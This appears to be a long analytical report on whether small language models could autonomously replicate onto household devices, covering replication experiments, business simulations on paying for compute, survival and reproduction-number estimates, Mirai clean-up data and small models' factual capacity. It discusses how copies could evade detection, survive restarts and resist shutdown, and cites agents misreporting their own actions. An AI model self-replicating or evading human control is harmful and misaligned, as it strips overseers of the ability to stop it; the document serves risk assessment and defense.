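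Kurtzer is right that Anthropic did not demonstrate self-replication in the strict sense, because the model in charge stayed on its server. This objection concerns ability and is the most serious one to the Anthropic test. It doesn't apply to Palisade's study, in which Qwen3.6-27B moved its own weights and the copy continued the chain of replication.

The complaint about hacking also holds for Anthropic's test, where the agent could enter every device without logging in. Zhou and Freeman had already said that this makes their result an upper bound on success in the real world. The test is therefore no evidence that a model can break into a device. Assuming access without a login would be absurd for a well-managed company server, but less so for the off-brand TV boxes that made up most of the Kimwolf network.

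Palisade's agents did have to break in, so the objection to their test is that the targets were too easy. Air and colleagues accept this, but reply that models are getting better at breaking in and that their main contribution is showing what happens after a break-in. This is a reasonable defense of the copying results, but it does not make 33% a good estimate of success against real machines, because an agent that can't break in never reaches the copying stage.

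The "no agency" objection is about whether a model would be inclined to replicate, so it matters little if a person starts the process. But the detail in the instructions does matter when judging ability. Palisade's prompt listed the main stages in order, and Guan and colleagues' harness divided the work into eight phases and required the agent to finish each one before starting the next. A criminal could provide the same help, but an agent acting on its own initiative would have to work out the plan itself.

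Kurtzer also wrote that Anthropic had engineered its experiment to succeed. If so, GLM-5.2's success proves less, but the small models' failure is more informative, because they could not complete the cycle even when every device was open to them. Unless a better harness would have changed the result, this is fairly strong evidence that the small models Anthropic tested were not yet able to replicate autonomously in October 2026.

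Others care less about the test conditions than about how quickly the results are changing. Casanova-Mazet, an expert interviewed by Live Science, called the trajectory the new part of Palisade's findings. The Dispute Index reports that Wharton business professor Ethan Mollick took Anthropic's post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. These are good reasons to repeat the tests, but rapid progress against easy targets doesn't show how soon a model could handle hard ones.

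The 33% rate was measured on datacenter hardware and may not hold for a quantized copy on a gaming card. Using that hardware also makes the test less realistic, since Air and colleagues acknowledge that few servers on the internet have enough graphics memory to receive a copy.

None of the three studies tested whether an agent could find suitable targets on the open internet. In Palisade's chain, the researchers set up each server so that the same name pointed to the next one, and the copies never had to search for a target. The other two teams' agents searched for machines themselves, but on small networks where every machine they found was open to attack. Guan and colleagues state that they did not measure the ability to find rare targets among well-protected machines.

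This gap could be very large for household replication. Suppose that one in 1,000 home connections led to a gaming PC with a suitable graphics card and a weakness the agent could exploit. If the agent had a 33% chance of success at each such PC, it would have to check about 3,000 connections for every replica. Ordinary scanning software could do most of the checking quickly, but network scanning is one of the signs that Air and colleagues expect defenders to look for, along with large file transfers and unusual use of graphics cards.

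The tests also included no defenders trying to stop the agent. Air and colleagues argue that defenders would struggle to keep up, because a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes while companies typically need ten days to detect an intruder. This comparison probably overstates the agent's advantage. The ten-day figure covers all kinds of intruders, many of whom try hard to stay unnoticed, whereas this agent has to move many gigabytes of weights and keep a graphics card busy.

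Guan and colleagues deliberately did not give their worm ways to hide, because these would have made it more useful to criminals, and they warn that someone else could add them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of hidden threats in AI agents, describes the worm experiments as stronger evidence that such a program can adapt than that it can operate covertly. It adds that familiar measures would still interrupt the spread, such as dividing networks into separate parts, isolating infected machines, canceling stolen passwords and installing security updates. Many households never take any of these steps. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, judges the threat less novel than it seems. Conventional malware already spreads through neglected devices, and the fixes that stop it would also close many of the openings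 that an AI agent could use.

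## Judging whether a small model could pay its way

In the replication tests, researchers provided all the machines. Outside a laboratory, an agent that rents servers has to earn money to pay for them, but one that takes over household devices may need no income because the owners pay for the electricity.

### What a month of running costs

Suppose an A100, the datacenter card used in many of the tests, rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Running one copy for 30 days, or 720 hours, would then cost $720 to $1,440. A gaming PC that draws 300 watts uses 216 kWh over the same period, which costs $32 to $65 at 15 to 30 cents per kWh. That is less than a twentieth of the A100's rental cost, and the PC's owner would pay it instead of the agent. A TV box that draws 5 watts would add at most about a dollar a month to its owner's bill.

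Rent also slows growth. A copy that earns $1,000 a month and pays $720 in rent has $280 left, so it needs more than two and a half months to save one month's rent for a second copy. An agent that runs on household devices or on servers it has broken into doesn't need money, because the owners pay for the hardware. Its growth depends instead on finding and keeping machines.

### Opening accounts and moving money

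RepliBench includes several of the steps involved in renting a server. In early 2025, the AI Security Institute tried them on seven leading models.

| Task | How the models did |
|---|---|
| Find their way around a cloud provider's website | Well |
| Rent a machine of a suitable size | Well |
| Make payments in cryptocurrency | Well |
| Persuade simulated people to give them money | Some success |
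| Pass an identity check like a bank's | No success |

Models often tried to draw the identity card from simple shapes, using ordinary graphics code. Some used an image generator, and others combined the two methods. The institute concluded that models would struggle to use the traditional financial system without human help. An agent could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, but could then buy only from sellers who accept it.

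Most of these tasks are about spending money. Only the persuasion task involves getting any, and it is weak evidence of whether an agent could earn a steady income. All seven models tested were frontier models, so small models may do worse.

### Household-sized models in charge of a shop

The most direct evidence on small models comes from a simulated grocery shop in Delhi. *KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026) had each of four open-weight models run the shop for 30 simulated days. All four ran at 4-bit precision, and the largest has 31 billion parameters, so a gaming PC could hold any of them. Each model played the manager, cashier, helper and bookkeeper. The manager could look up the shop's cash and stock but had to rely on the other three to report what they had done.

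The table gives the average profit over three runs, with dollar amounts at roughly 90 rupees to the dollar.

| Who ran the shop | Profit in rupees | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed script | +103,434 | +1,150 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +13,683 | +150 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −3,730 | −40 |
| Nobody | −114,995 | −1,280 |
| LFM2.5-8B | −126,554 | −1,410 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −193,411 | −2,150 |

Two of the models did worse than if they had done nothing, because they kept buying goods they couldn't sell. LFM2.5-8B limited its losses by going home at opening time on most of the later days, while gpt-oss-20b kept trading and lost more.

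The gap between the script and the models is partly due to the test's design. The script could see the stock without asking anyone, and it always wrote to suppliers in their own language. Gemma 4 31B lost 42% of its Hindi emails because it wrote them in the wrong language. There were also so few runs that luck affected the results. Gemma's ranged from a profit of 37,226 rupees to a loss of 40,762, so the test doesn't show which of the top two models is better. Still, neither came close to the script in any run.

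Good scores on short tests did not predict success here. By its developer's figures, LFM2.5-8B had the best score of the four models on a benchmark of using software tools to help telephone customers. Each conversation in that benchmark is a separate task, so mistakes do not carry over from one to the next, whereas in a shop they carry over from day to day.

A 9-billion-parameter model did much better in another simulation. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, had eleven models manage a lending company's finances for 132 simulated months. Qwen3.5-9B, which set up eight kinds of hardware for Anthropic, kept the company solvent to the end in four of its five runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in half of its runs, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 in one of five, and GPT-5.4 in none. Two human finance professionals also succeeded.

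Qwen3.5-9B survived largely because it kept submitting funding requests. It raised an average of $92 million from investors and lenders, although they turned down about three-quarters of its requests. GPT-5.4 took no action in 99% of months and ran out of cash. The result suggests that a small model can keep working on a problem over a long period, which would be useful to an agent operating on its own. But it is weak evidence that the model could earn money, since the company already had $15 million and 5,000 borrowers when the model took over, and a runaway agent would find few investors. Five runs are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

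### What larger models earn

Most other business simulations have tested larger models. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models each ran online stores for a year. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each ran a startup for a year, and in *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven each ran a supermarket for 180 days. The table shows how much the best models had at the end.

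| Simulation | Starting money | Best proprietary model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E-Commerce Bench* | ¥100,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol, ¥1,431,000 | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, ¥416,000 |
| *YC-Bench* | $200,000 | Claude Opus 4.6, $1.27 million | GLM-5, $1.21 million |
| *RetailBench* | 30,000 | GPT-5.5, 24,351 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 10,121 |

Open-weight models can nearly match proprietary ones, and GLM-5 did so at about an eleventh of the cost of Claude Opus 4.6. But these open-weight models are far too large for a gaming PC. Fan and colleagues mostly work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen model that ranked first among open-weight models in their test.

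Even the largest models often lose money. Both supermarket results in the table are losses, even though each comes from the model's best run. The other five models didn't last the full 180 days. In the startup test, only five of the 12 models made a profit on average.

Simple rules often do better than language models. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five models managed 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000 yuan, a rule-based script with 211,000, and the other four models with 92,000 to 148,000. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a script that used no language model turned $1 million into $15.76 million, more than any of the models did. But the people who wrote these scripts understood the simulated businesses, and an agent entering an unfamiliar market would lack that knowledge.

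The amounts depend heavily on how generous the simulation is. GPT-5.6 Sol made a profit of ¥1.33 million, more than $180,000, in a simulated year of running online stores. In an August 2026 competition between simulated vending machines, it finished the year with less than the winner, Claude Opus 5, whose balance averaged $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Comparing a model with a script or a person in the same simulation is therefore more informative than its profit alone. For a version of the vending business without this competition, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives an estimate of about $63,000 a year for a good human strategy.

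### How agents lose money

Many losses begin with an error about what has already happened. In one run of the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered when they were still on the way. It failed to stock the machine, emailed a support team that did not exist, and declared the business closed. When the daily fees continued, it sent an "emergency" complaint about unauthorized charges.

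Small models make similar mistakes. In the Delhi shop, gpt-oss-20b, playing the helper, reported a payment of 10,000 rupees that was not in the accounts and that it had no way to make. That night, playing the bookkeeper, it contradicted the report. It also placed the same bulk order with two suppliers and paid both. It sent thousands of messages to suppliers that did not exist, even though each message bounced back with a list of the real suppliers. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, however, reported their sales correctly every day.

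Agents also fail to learn from mistakes they have already corrected. Shi and colleagues saw GLM-5.3-Flash make four requests, each for four units of a product, when the warehouse had only three. After the simulation rejected all four, the agent sent the three units to one site, but it made the same four impossible requests five days later. Another model, Kimi K3, ordered 80 more units of a product when it had 2,158 in the warehouse and had sold none for weeks. Keeping notes helps. In a study by He and colleagues that deleted all but the last 20 turns of each agent's record, the best predictor of success was how well a model used its notes. An agent on a gaming card would face a similar limit on its record.

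Being cheated is another risk. In the startup simulation, dishonest clients whose jobs turned out much larger than promised accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. Every model that Fan and colleagues tested also paid some fraudulent suppliers, who received from 0.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's spending to 20% of Qwen3.5-Plus's. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most despite losing 18% of its spending this way.

A profitable plan can also fail because bills come due before the income arrives. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17 in two of its five runs of the online stores, before the platform had released any revenue to it. An agent that rents a server would face the same problem, because it would usually have to pay the provider before earning anything.

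### Agents with real money

Anthropic's Project Vend put a version of Claude in charge of a real shop in its San Francisco office. After the first phase, Anthropic said it would not hire the agent because it had made too many mistakes. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase, with newer models and better tools. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London.

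The agent researched products, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. People approved its purchases, delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. They also corrected its bad decisions. An employee proposed fixing the price of a large delivery of onions in advance, and the agent was ready to agree until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. During a vote on a name for a new AI manager, another employee convinced the agent, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one suggestion. The agent then announced that the person who had suggested the name was the shop's actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in.

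Requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before it made an offer was one of the most effective changes. The AI manager, a second agent, helped less. It reduced discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same model, so they had many of the same weaknesses.

Other real shops have had similar help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents made all the business decisions but could pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and restocking. In these projects, people supplied the premises and the customers were often colleagues. The projects show that a large model can make sensible commercial decisions with support, but not that an agent could start a business, open its own accounts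 and pay for its computing without help.

### Paid remote work

Online work seems better suited to an agent because it requires no physical labor. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real projects from the freelance market, including software, architecture and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. The Decoder reports their total value as $144,000, an average of $600 per project.

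According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects to a professional standard. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The best agent completed 2.5% when the benchmark came out less than eight months earlier. All these agents used frontier models, and a small model would probably do much worse.

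To rent an A100, an agent would need to complete between 1.2 and 2.4 average projects a month. It would have to attempt about 8 to 15 projects at Fable 5's success rate, or 48 to 96 at a 2.5% success rate. Each would take a professional about 25 hours. The projects that agents can complete probably pay less than average, which would raise these numbers.

An agent may find it harder to get work than to do it. The benchmark gives each agent a complete project, so the agent doesn't have to win a client's trust, negotiate a price or collect payment. On a real freelance site, an agent that failed five projects out of six would soon get bad reviews that put off new clients. Many sites also check freelancers' identities, and every model in RepliBench failed at that step.

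### Comparing income with costs

Qwen3.8-27B's average profit in the Delhi shop, about $150 over 30 days, would pay for the electricity of at least two gaming PCs but only 11 to 21% of the rent for an A100. Even the best single run by any of the four models, worth about $410, would fall well short of that rent. But a quantized 27-billion-parameter model doesn't need an A100 and could rent a smaller card. It would break even at a rent of about 21 cents an hour, assuming it could earn as much outside the simulation.

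That assumption is generous, because the model began with a stocked shop, regular customers and cash, and an agent on a stolen PC has none of these. A more realistic starting income from honest work is zero. Fraud might bring in money sooner, since the models in RepliBench had some success at persuading people to hand it over, but those were frontier models and the people were simulated.

A frontier model could come closer to covering its hardware rental. Claude Opus 5's winning balance works out to at most $930 a month, enough to rent an A100 at $1 an hour but not at $2. A model like that would almost certainly need far more than one A100, though, so its costs would be much higher.

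Given these figures, today's small models are unlikely to replicate by renting servers. The figures matter much less for an agent on household devices, which can keep running even if every business it tries fails. Poor results in business simulations are therefore weak evidence against replication in homes.

If the household knows about the agent and wants payment, the agent would again need a steady income. The owner of a gaming PC would expect at least the $32 to $65 for electricity, plus something for the use of the machine. If the owner could make $100 a month by renting the PC to someone else, the agent would have to offer about as much. It could pay in cryptocurrency without passing an identity check.

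A paid host might also do things the agent can't, such as opening a bank account or restarting the PC after a crash. The more the host does, the less autonomous the replication is. An agent that pays for a machine and does everything else itself is still close to the definition of autonomous replication, but one that depends on its host to handle its money or repair its software is not. The host can also end the arrangement at any time, and would have good reason to after the first missed payment.

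## Judging whether copies would last and multiply

A copy on a hijacked device pays no rent, but it still has to survive long enough to make more copies.

### The growth condition

Suppose each copy makes *b* new working copies a day and lasts *L* days on average. It makes *b* × *L* copies in its lifetime, and the population grows only if that number is greater than 1. Epidemiologists call the equivalent number for a disease its basic reproduction number, or R₀. According to 爱范儿, Anthropic's researchers apply the idea to defense. Defenders wouldn't have to find every copy, because a worm with an R₀ below 1 eventually dies out.

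If the population doubles every 3 days with no removals, which fits the projection by Zhou and Freeman, *b* is ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.23 new copies per copy per day. Each copy therefore makes a new one about every 4.3 days, and the population dies out if copies last less than that on average.

| Average life of a copy | Copies made in that time | What happens to the population | Chance that a line started by one copy dies out |
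|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.7 | Halves about every 7 days | 100% |
| 7 days | 1.6 | Doubles about every 8 days | 62% |
| 14 days | 3.2 | Doubles about every 4.3 days | 31% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | Doubles about every 3.5 days | 14% |

The last column assumes that copying and removal happen at random, so a population that would grow on average can still disappear while it has only a few copies. The table also assumes an endless supply of suitable devices, but real growth would slow as they ran out.

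A new copy every 4.3 days is plausible if one installation takes 28 to 51 hours and some attempts fail. But that estimate assumes each copy needs only one installation, and a model split across fifteen TV boxes needs fifteen new boxes for each copy. If the boxes were set up one at a time, at 28 to 51 hours each, a new copy would take 18 to 32 days. Ordinary software could repeat the first setup on identical boxes, so the real time might be much shorter.

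Splitting the model across several boxes also shortens a copy's life. If a TV box lasts 30 days on average before someone resets or unplugs it, a group of fifteen loses its first box after about 2 days. Without spares, that loss ends the copy, and each box would have to last 65 days on average for the group to last 4.3 days. With spares, the agent could keep running, but it would have to replace a box about every two days.

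The measured reproduction number was zero for the small models that Anthropic tested, even though nobody was removing copies. 林 reports that in the eight-machine test, neither Qwen3.5-9B nor Gemma 4 26B got any model running that counted. Qwen3.6-27B replicated in a third of its attempts against Palisade's easy targets, so each copy would need to attack more than three such targets in its lifetime for the population to grow.

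### What persistence requires of a model

The AI Security Institute defines persistence as keeping access to new computing power and avoiding a return to human control for extended periods. The second part is shutdown evasion, so a copy that restarts after a power cut but does nothing when its owner starts deleting it meets only the first part.

Scores for persistence are low, and most are old. The leading models of early 2025 struggled with it in RepliBench, and SOCK tested nothing above level 2. The RepliBench paper concluded that the models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

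METR has more recently measured models' 50% time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives horizons of about 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It also reports a drop in the doubling time from seven months to four. If that rate has continued, the best models would have reached about 57 hours by December 2026, well past the 20 hours that METR considered too short for rogue replication.

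These are all frontier models. Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of one in three suggests that its time horizon for this kind of work is shorter than the time an expert would need for Palisade's task. Letting a model work for longer doesn't necessarily make up for a short time horizon. On RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, the best agents beat human experts when both had two hours, but Tom's Hardware reports that the experts scored roughly twice as high as the top agent when both had 32 hours.

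A copy with a short time horizon could still last a long time, because the horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long a program can keep running. Conventional malware can stay on a device for months without any intelligence. Survival depends on how often something breaks that only the model can fix. Suppose a copy faces one repair a week that would take an expert an hour, and its time horizon is also one hour. Half of the copies would fail each week, so the average copy would last two weeks, long enough for the population in the table to grow. If the same problem came up every day, the average copy would last two days and the population would die out.

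### What ends a copy in a home

The most common threat to a copy is someone switching off the device. This stopped Mirai, the conventional malware from the clean-up study described earlier, because it ran from the device's temporary memory. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues infected seven devices with Mirai and restarted them. None was running Mirai afterwards, although one still had the malware's file.

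An AI copy should survive restarts better. Its weights are too large to keep only in memory, which a restart wipes, so the agent would probably save them to storage. It would then need to set the inference engine and harness to start automatically after a restart. The Claude agent of 2023 failed at this, but more recent agents have passed simple versions of the task. A factory reset is a greater threat to the copy, since it normally deletes everything the agent has added.

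An owner might also notice a problem. On a PC with a 24 GB graphics card, a 27-billion-parameter model and its overhead take up most of the card's memory, so a demanding game would run badly or fail to start. The fans would also be louder than usual when the computer seemed idle. On a TV box, the likely signs are stuttering video, a slow connection and perhaps heat, though Saxton's small board ran a 1-billion-parameter model without overheating. Many owners would blame the device's age, but they might still replace the box.

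Updates can remove a copy or close the opening it came through, but many household devices rarely get them. Of the 60 customers in the Mirai study who remembered reading their internet provider's warning, only one mentioned updating a device's built-in software, and only one said they had thrown the device away.

Internet providers could notice the transfers. A quantized 27-billion-parameter model is about 15 GB, which is a lot for one home to send to another. That would still be less conspicuous than the transfers experts discussed in Live Science, which involved hundreds of gigabytes crossing a monitored company network. Many households download several gigabytes of video in an evening, so the amount of data alone is a weak signal. The direction and destination are more informative, because an old TV box has little reason to upload gigabytes to a stranger's home.

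爱范儿 adds that a model split across several devices produces constant traffic between them. This pattern would be unusual, but the amount of data would be small. Each device passes on a few thousand numbers per token, probably less than 10 KB. At 0.39 tokens per second, that comes to at most about 340 MB a day if the model writes all day, which is less than an hour of high-definition video usually uses. Providers would have to look for groups of household devices that keep exchanging data, since no single device would use an alarming amount.

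### How quickly homes got rid of Mirai

The best evidence on how long an infection lasts in a home comes from the Mirai study, which Anthropic cites. Çetin and colleagues worked with a European internet provider that put some infected customers in a *walled garden*, a restricted connection that reached only 41 approved websites and showed cleanup instructions. They randomly assigned 123 customers to the walled garden, an email or no notice, and followed others for comparison. They counted a customer as clean only if the customer disappeared from the infection data within 14 days and stayed out of it for another 21.

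| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walled garden, improved instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Infections disappeared in 92% of cases with quarantine and 74% with no notice at all. Quarantine clearly helped, but the groups were small, so the true benefit could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 percentage points. People often quote the 92% alone, which makes the clean-up sound much more effective than it was.

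Çetin and colleagues attribute much of this natural clean-up to people switching off or unplugging their devices. About 37% of the infections in the group that received no notice disappeared within an hour. Business customers probably kept their devices on for longer, which would explain why their infections lasted longer. Infections on a TV box left permanently on standby may last longer for the same reason.

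A rough comparison of the study's figures with the 4.3-day threshold suggests that quarantine would turn growth into decline. Over the first 14 days, an infection lasted about 5.5 days on average without notice and just under 3 days with quarantine. At 0.23 new copies a day, those averages would give reproduction numbers of about 1.3 and 0.7, respectively.

If the devices still infected after 14 days stayed infected for another 30 days on average, the reproduction numbers would rise to about 3.1 and 1.2, and the population would grow in both cases. A small number of neglected devices can therefore sustain a population even when most owners act quickly. These figures understate the effect of quarantine, though, because an infected device in a walled garden can't reach new targets.

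An AI copy could last longer than Mirai because its files would survive a restart, the main cause of natural clean-up, but it could be easier to spot because it would use far more memory, processing power and data. The study included few devices like the ones in Anthropic's experiment. Çetin and colleagues could identify only 124 of 343 devices, and seven of those were set-top boxes. About half of the cameras and video recorders they identified were still infected after 14 days, compared with a fifth of the routers and storage devices, although the differences were not statistically significant.

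Infections were hard to detect even with Mirai, which scans the internet so aggressively that outsiders can see it. The provider relied on a daily list of infected addresses that included only about a tenth of those in another source. The 92% cleanup rate applies only to customers the provider knew were infected. If providers found half of all infected homes and cleaned 92% of them, and the other half were cleaned at the natural rate, about 83% of all infected homes would be clean after two weeks.

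Mirai rarely returned to customers' devices once it was gone, and nobody knows why. In the laboratory, six of the seven devices became infected again after restarting, on average within 2 to 47 minutes. But of the 97 customers followed for longest, only five had another infection in the next five months. Reconnecting a device differently or resetting the router might protect it, but that would not explain why customers who received no notice also avoided reinfection.

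### A population the size of Kimwolf

爱范儿 reports from the Anthropic study that Kimwolf, at its peak of more than two million devices, would support about 133,000 copies of Gemma 4 26B, with fifteen TV boxes running each copy. Together they would have the computing power of the roughly 40 H100 chips mentioned earlier.

Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings, or 51 days if each doubling takes 3 days and no copies are removed. If copies lasted 14 days on average, it would take about 74 days, and if they lasted 7 days, about 134. The agent would also have to capture almost every device that Kimwolf did. Conventional malware would compete for the same devices, and Mirai's quick return in the laboratory shows how soon such malware can infect an unprotected device. Other malware would often arrive before an agent that needs a day or more per installation.

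At 0.39 tokens per second each, 133,000 copies would write about 52,000 tokens per second, or 4.5 billion a day. That is enough for about 22 million 200-token emails a day, ignoring the time spent reading. The copies could produce a great deal of spam, run many slow scams at once, or try common passwords and known weaknesses on large numbers of devices. Kinniment and colleagues worried about similar low-skill crime. The AI Security Institute describes possible harms ranging from an unusually malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

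The population would be much worse at any single difficult task. Each copy would take about 13 hours to complete the 40-step session described earlier, however many copies there were. The copies could divide up a large project, but none would be more capable than Gemma 4 26B, which couldn't complete Anthropic's replication test.

The computing power is also modest for a criminal group with money. Renting 40 H100s at $3 an hour per chip would cost about $86,000 a month, and they would be much easier to use. Two million hijacked devices are already valuable without a language model, because whoever controls them can flood websites with traffic or disguise where an attack comes from. The language model would mainly let the network deal with unfamiliar devices and keep going if the person who started it lost control.

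### Whether the lack of an off switch matters

Zhou and Freeman argue that a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off. Guan and colleagues make the same claim about their worm in a passage that Import AI (2026) quotes. The claim is correct if every copy carries its own model. It didn't apply to Anthropic's eight-machine test or to the main experiment by Guan and colleagues, because both relied on central hardware.

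Even without an off switch, copies may share weaknesses. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that a security researcher bought several of the TV box models most common in Kimwolf and found that virtually all shipped with a remote debugging feature turned on. If copies spread mainly through that feature, turning it off would block new infections on every box that received the change. Makers of off-brand boxes may never send an update, but regulators can stop shops from selling more of these boxes. 爱范儿 reports that Britain and some other places already ban default passwords on connected devices.

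Internet providers can also intervene. Çetin and colleagues found that almost 88% of the addresses infected with Mirai worldwide belonged to consumer broadband networks. A provider can quarantine a customer by restricting their connection, without knowing which device is infected, and customers can solve the problem without understanding it. About a third of the quarantined customers ran an antivirus program on their PC, which couldn't clean a camera or a TV box. Many also disconnected a device, and about 90% of those who had run antivirus were clean within two weeks.

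Getting providers to do this is harder. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, some couldn't work, and a few threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider pays for those calls, while much of the benefit goes to people on other networks. *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022) describes the same concern about NOTICE, a Japanese program for finding vulnerable household devices. Experience with earlier clean-up campaigns had suggested that providers would have little reason to invest. A few uncooperative providers could leave enough infected homes for the population to survive and spread back to networks that had already cleaned up.

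## How much a small model can know, and what retrieval adds

To repair itself on an unfamiliar device, a copy needs to work out what has gone wrong and to know facts such as which version of an inference engine runs on an old processor. Small models have nearly caught up with much larger ones on broad tests of ability. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, points out that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored one point less than GLM-5.2, which is more than 25 times as large. But small models still recall far fewer facts than large ones.

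### Why facts take more room than reasoning

A short method can solve any number of problems. Someone who has learned long division, for example, can divide numbers they have never seen before. Facts don't generalize in this way, because knowing when one university opened doesn't tell you when another did. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese hacking contest that began in 2014. A model can't work out that date by reasoning, so it has to store it.

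Information theory sets a minimum on the storage a fact needs. If an institution could have opened in any of about 500 years, recording the right one takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. This falls a little if some years are more likely than others, but better training can't remove the rest. Developers can still keep improving a small model's reasoning without making the model larger, because better training can teach it a more general method that replaces many special cases.

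### Two measurements of capacity

In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) measured how many facts a model can hold. They trained models on invented biographies, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because the details were random, they could calculate the minimum information a model must contain to reproduce them as accurately as it did. Models of many sizes and designs reached about 2 bits per parameter. The models could use this knowledge to answer questions, not just recite sentences.

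Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much the trained models could compress those strings. Their figure includes everything a model retains from its training data, even information that could never answer a question. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts about people, so the higher number doesn't mean that models stored facts more efficiently in 2025 than in 2024.

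The result also depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a method similar to Morris and colleagues' on a different task and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. The models Morris and colleagues list for their measurement have at most about 7 million parameters, so applying any of these figures to a model with billions is a large extrapolation. The 2-bit figure is the most useful for estimating factual knowledge, but it is only a rough guide.

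### What the ceiling means for a household model

At 2 bits per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model can hold 18 billion bits, or 2.25 GB, of knowledge. A 744-billion-parameter model such as GLM-5 can hold 186 GB. The table also covers two less favorable conditions that Allen-Zhu and Li tested.

| Parameters | Each fact seen 1,000 times in training, 2 bits | Each fact seen 100 times, 1 bit | Weights quantized to 4 bits, 0.7 bits |
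|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 2.25 GB | 1.1 GB | 0.8 GB |
| 27 billion | 6.75 GB | 3.4 GB | 2.4 GB |
| 744 billion | 186 GB | 93 GB | 65 GB |

The figures in the table are upper limits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the first column's limit for a 7-billion-parameter model, 14 billion bits, is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Small models fall short of this mainly because most obscure facts appear in the training data far fewer than 1,000 times and because useless text interferes with learning. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge from facts they had seen 100 times as they did without the junk. When the useful text carried a special label, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, they stored about half as much as without the junk.

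Quantization matters more for a household model. Storing the weights in 8 bits did not reduce capacity in these experiments, but storing them in 4 bits reduced it by about two-thirds. At that rate, a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would hold little more than a 9-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. The experiments probably overstate the loss in practice, because the researchers had filled their models to capacity and used one early quantization method.

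### How many facts real models recall

Li tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity, which they had to answer from memory. One of the easiest questions is what the capital of Norway is, and one of the hardest is which body of water a minor Russian river flows into. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the open-weight models. The overall score is the average across all seven levels.

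| Model | Parameters | Overall | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 14% | 46% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 44% | 98% | 68% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 47% | 99% | 68% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 52% | 99% | 84% | 17% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 74% | 99% | 97% | 82% |

Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The 9-billion-parameter model does almost as well as GLM-5 on common facts but recalls very few obscure ones. This suggests that a small model installing software will recall the standard Linux commands but not the peculiarities of an off-brand TV box.

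The method exaggerates the effect of size. Li sorted the questions into levels according to which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Level 5 questions are those that a 235-billion-parameter model missed and a 1-trillion-parameter model answered, so small models were almost certain to do badly on them. But *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found the same general pattern without relying on Li's questions. Across 16 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, factual recall rose steadily with the logarithm of size.

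Both studies found that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters predict its knowledge better than its active parameters do. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 3 billion active parameters, scored 55% on Li's test, slightly more than the 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token. A PC with plenty of ordinary memory can therefore run a fairly knowledgeable model at a reasonable speed.

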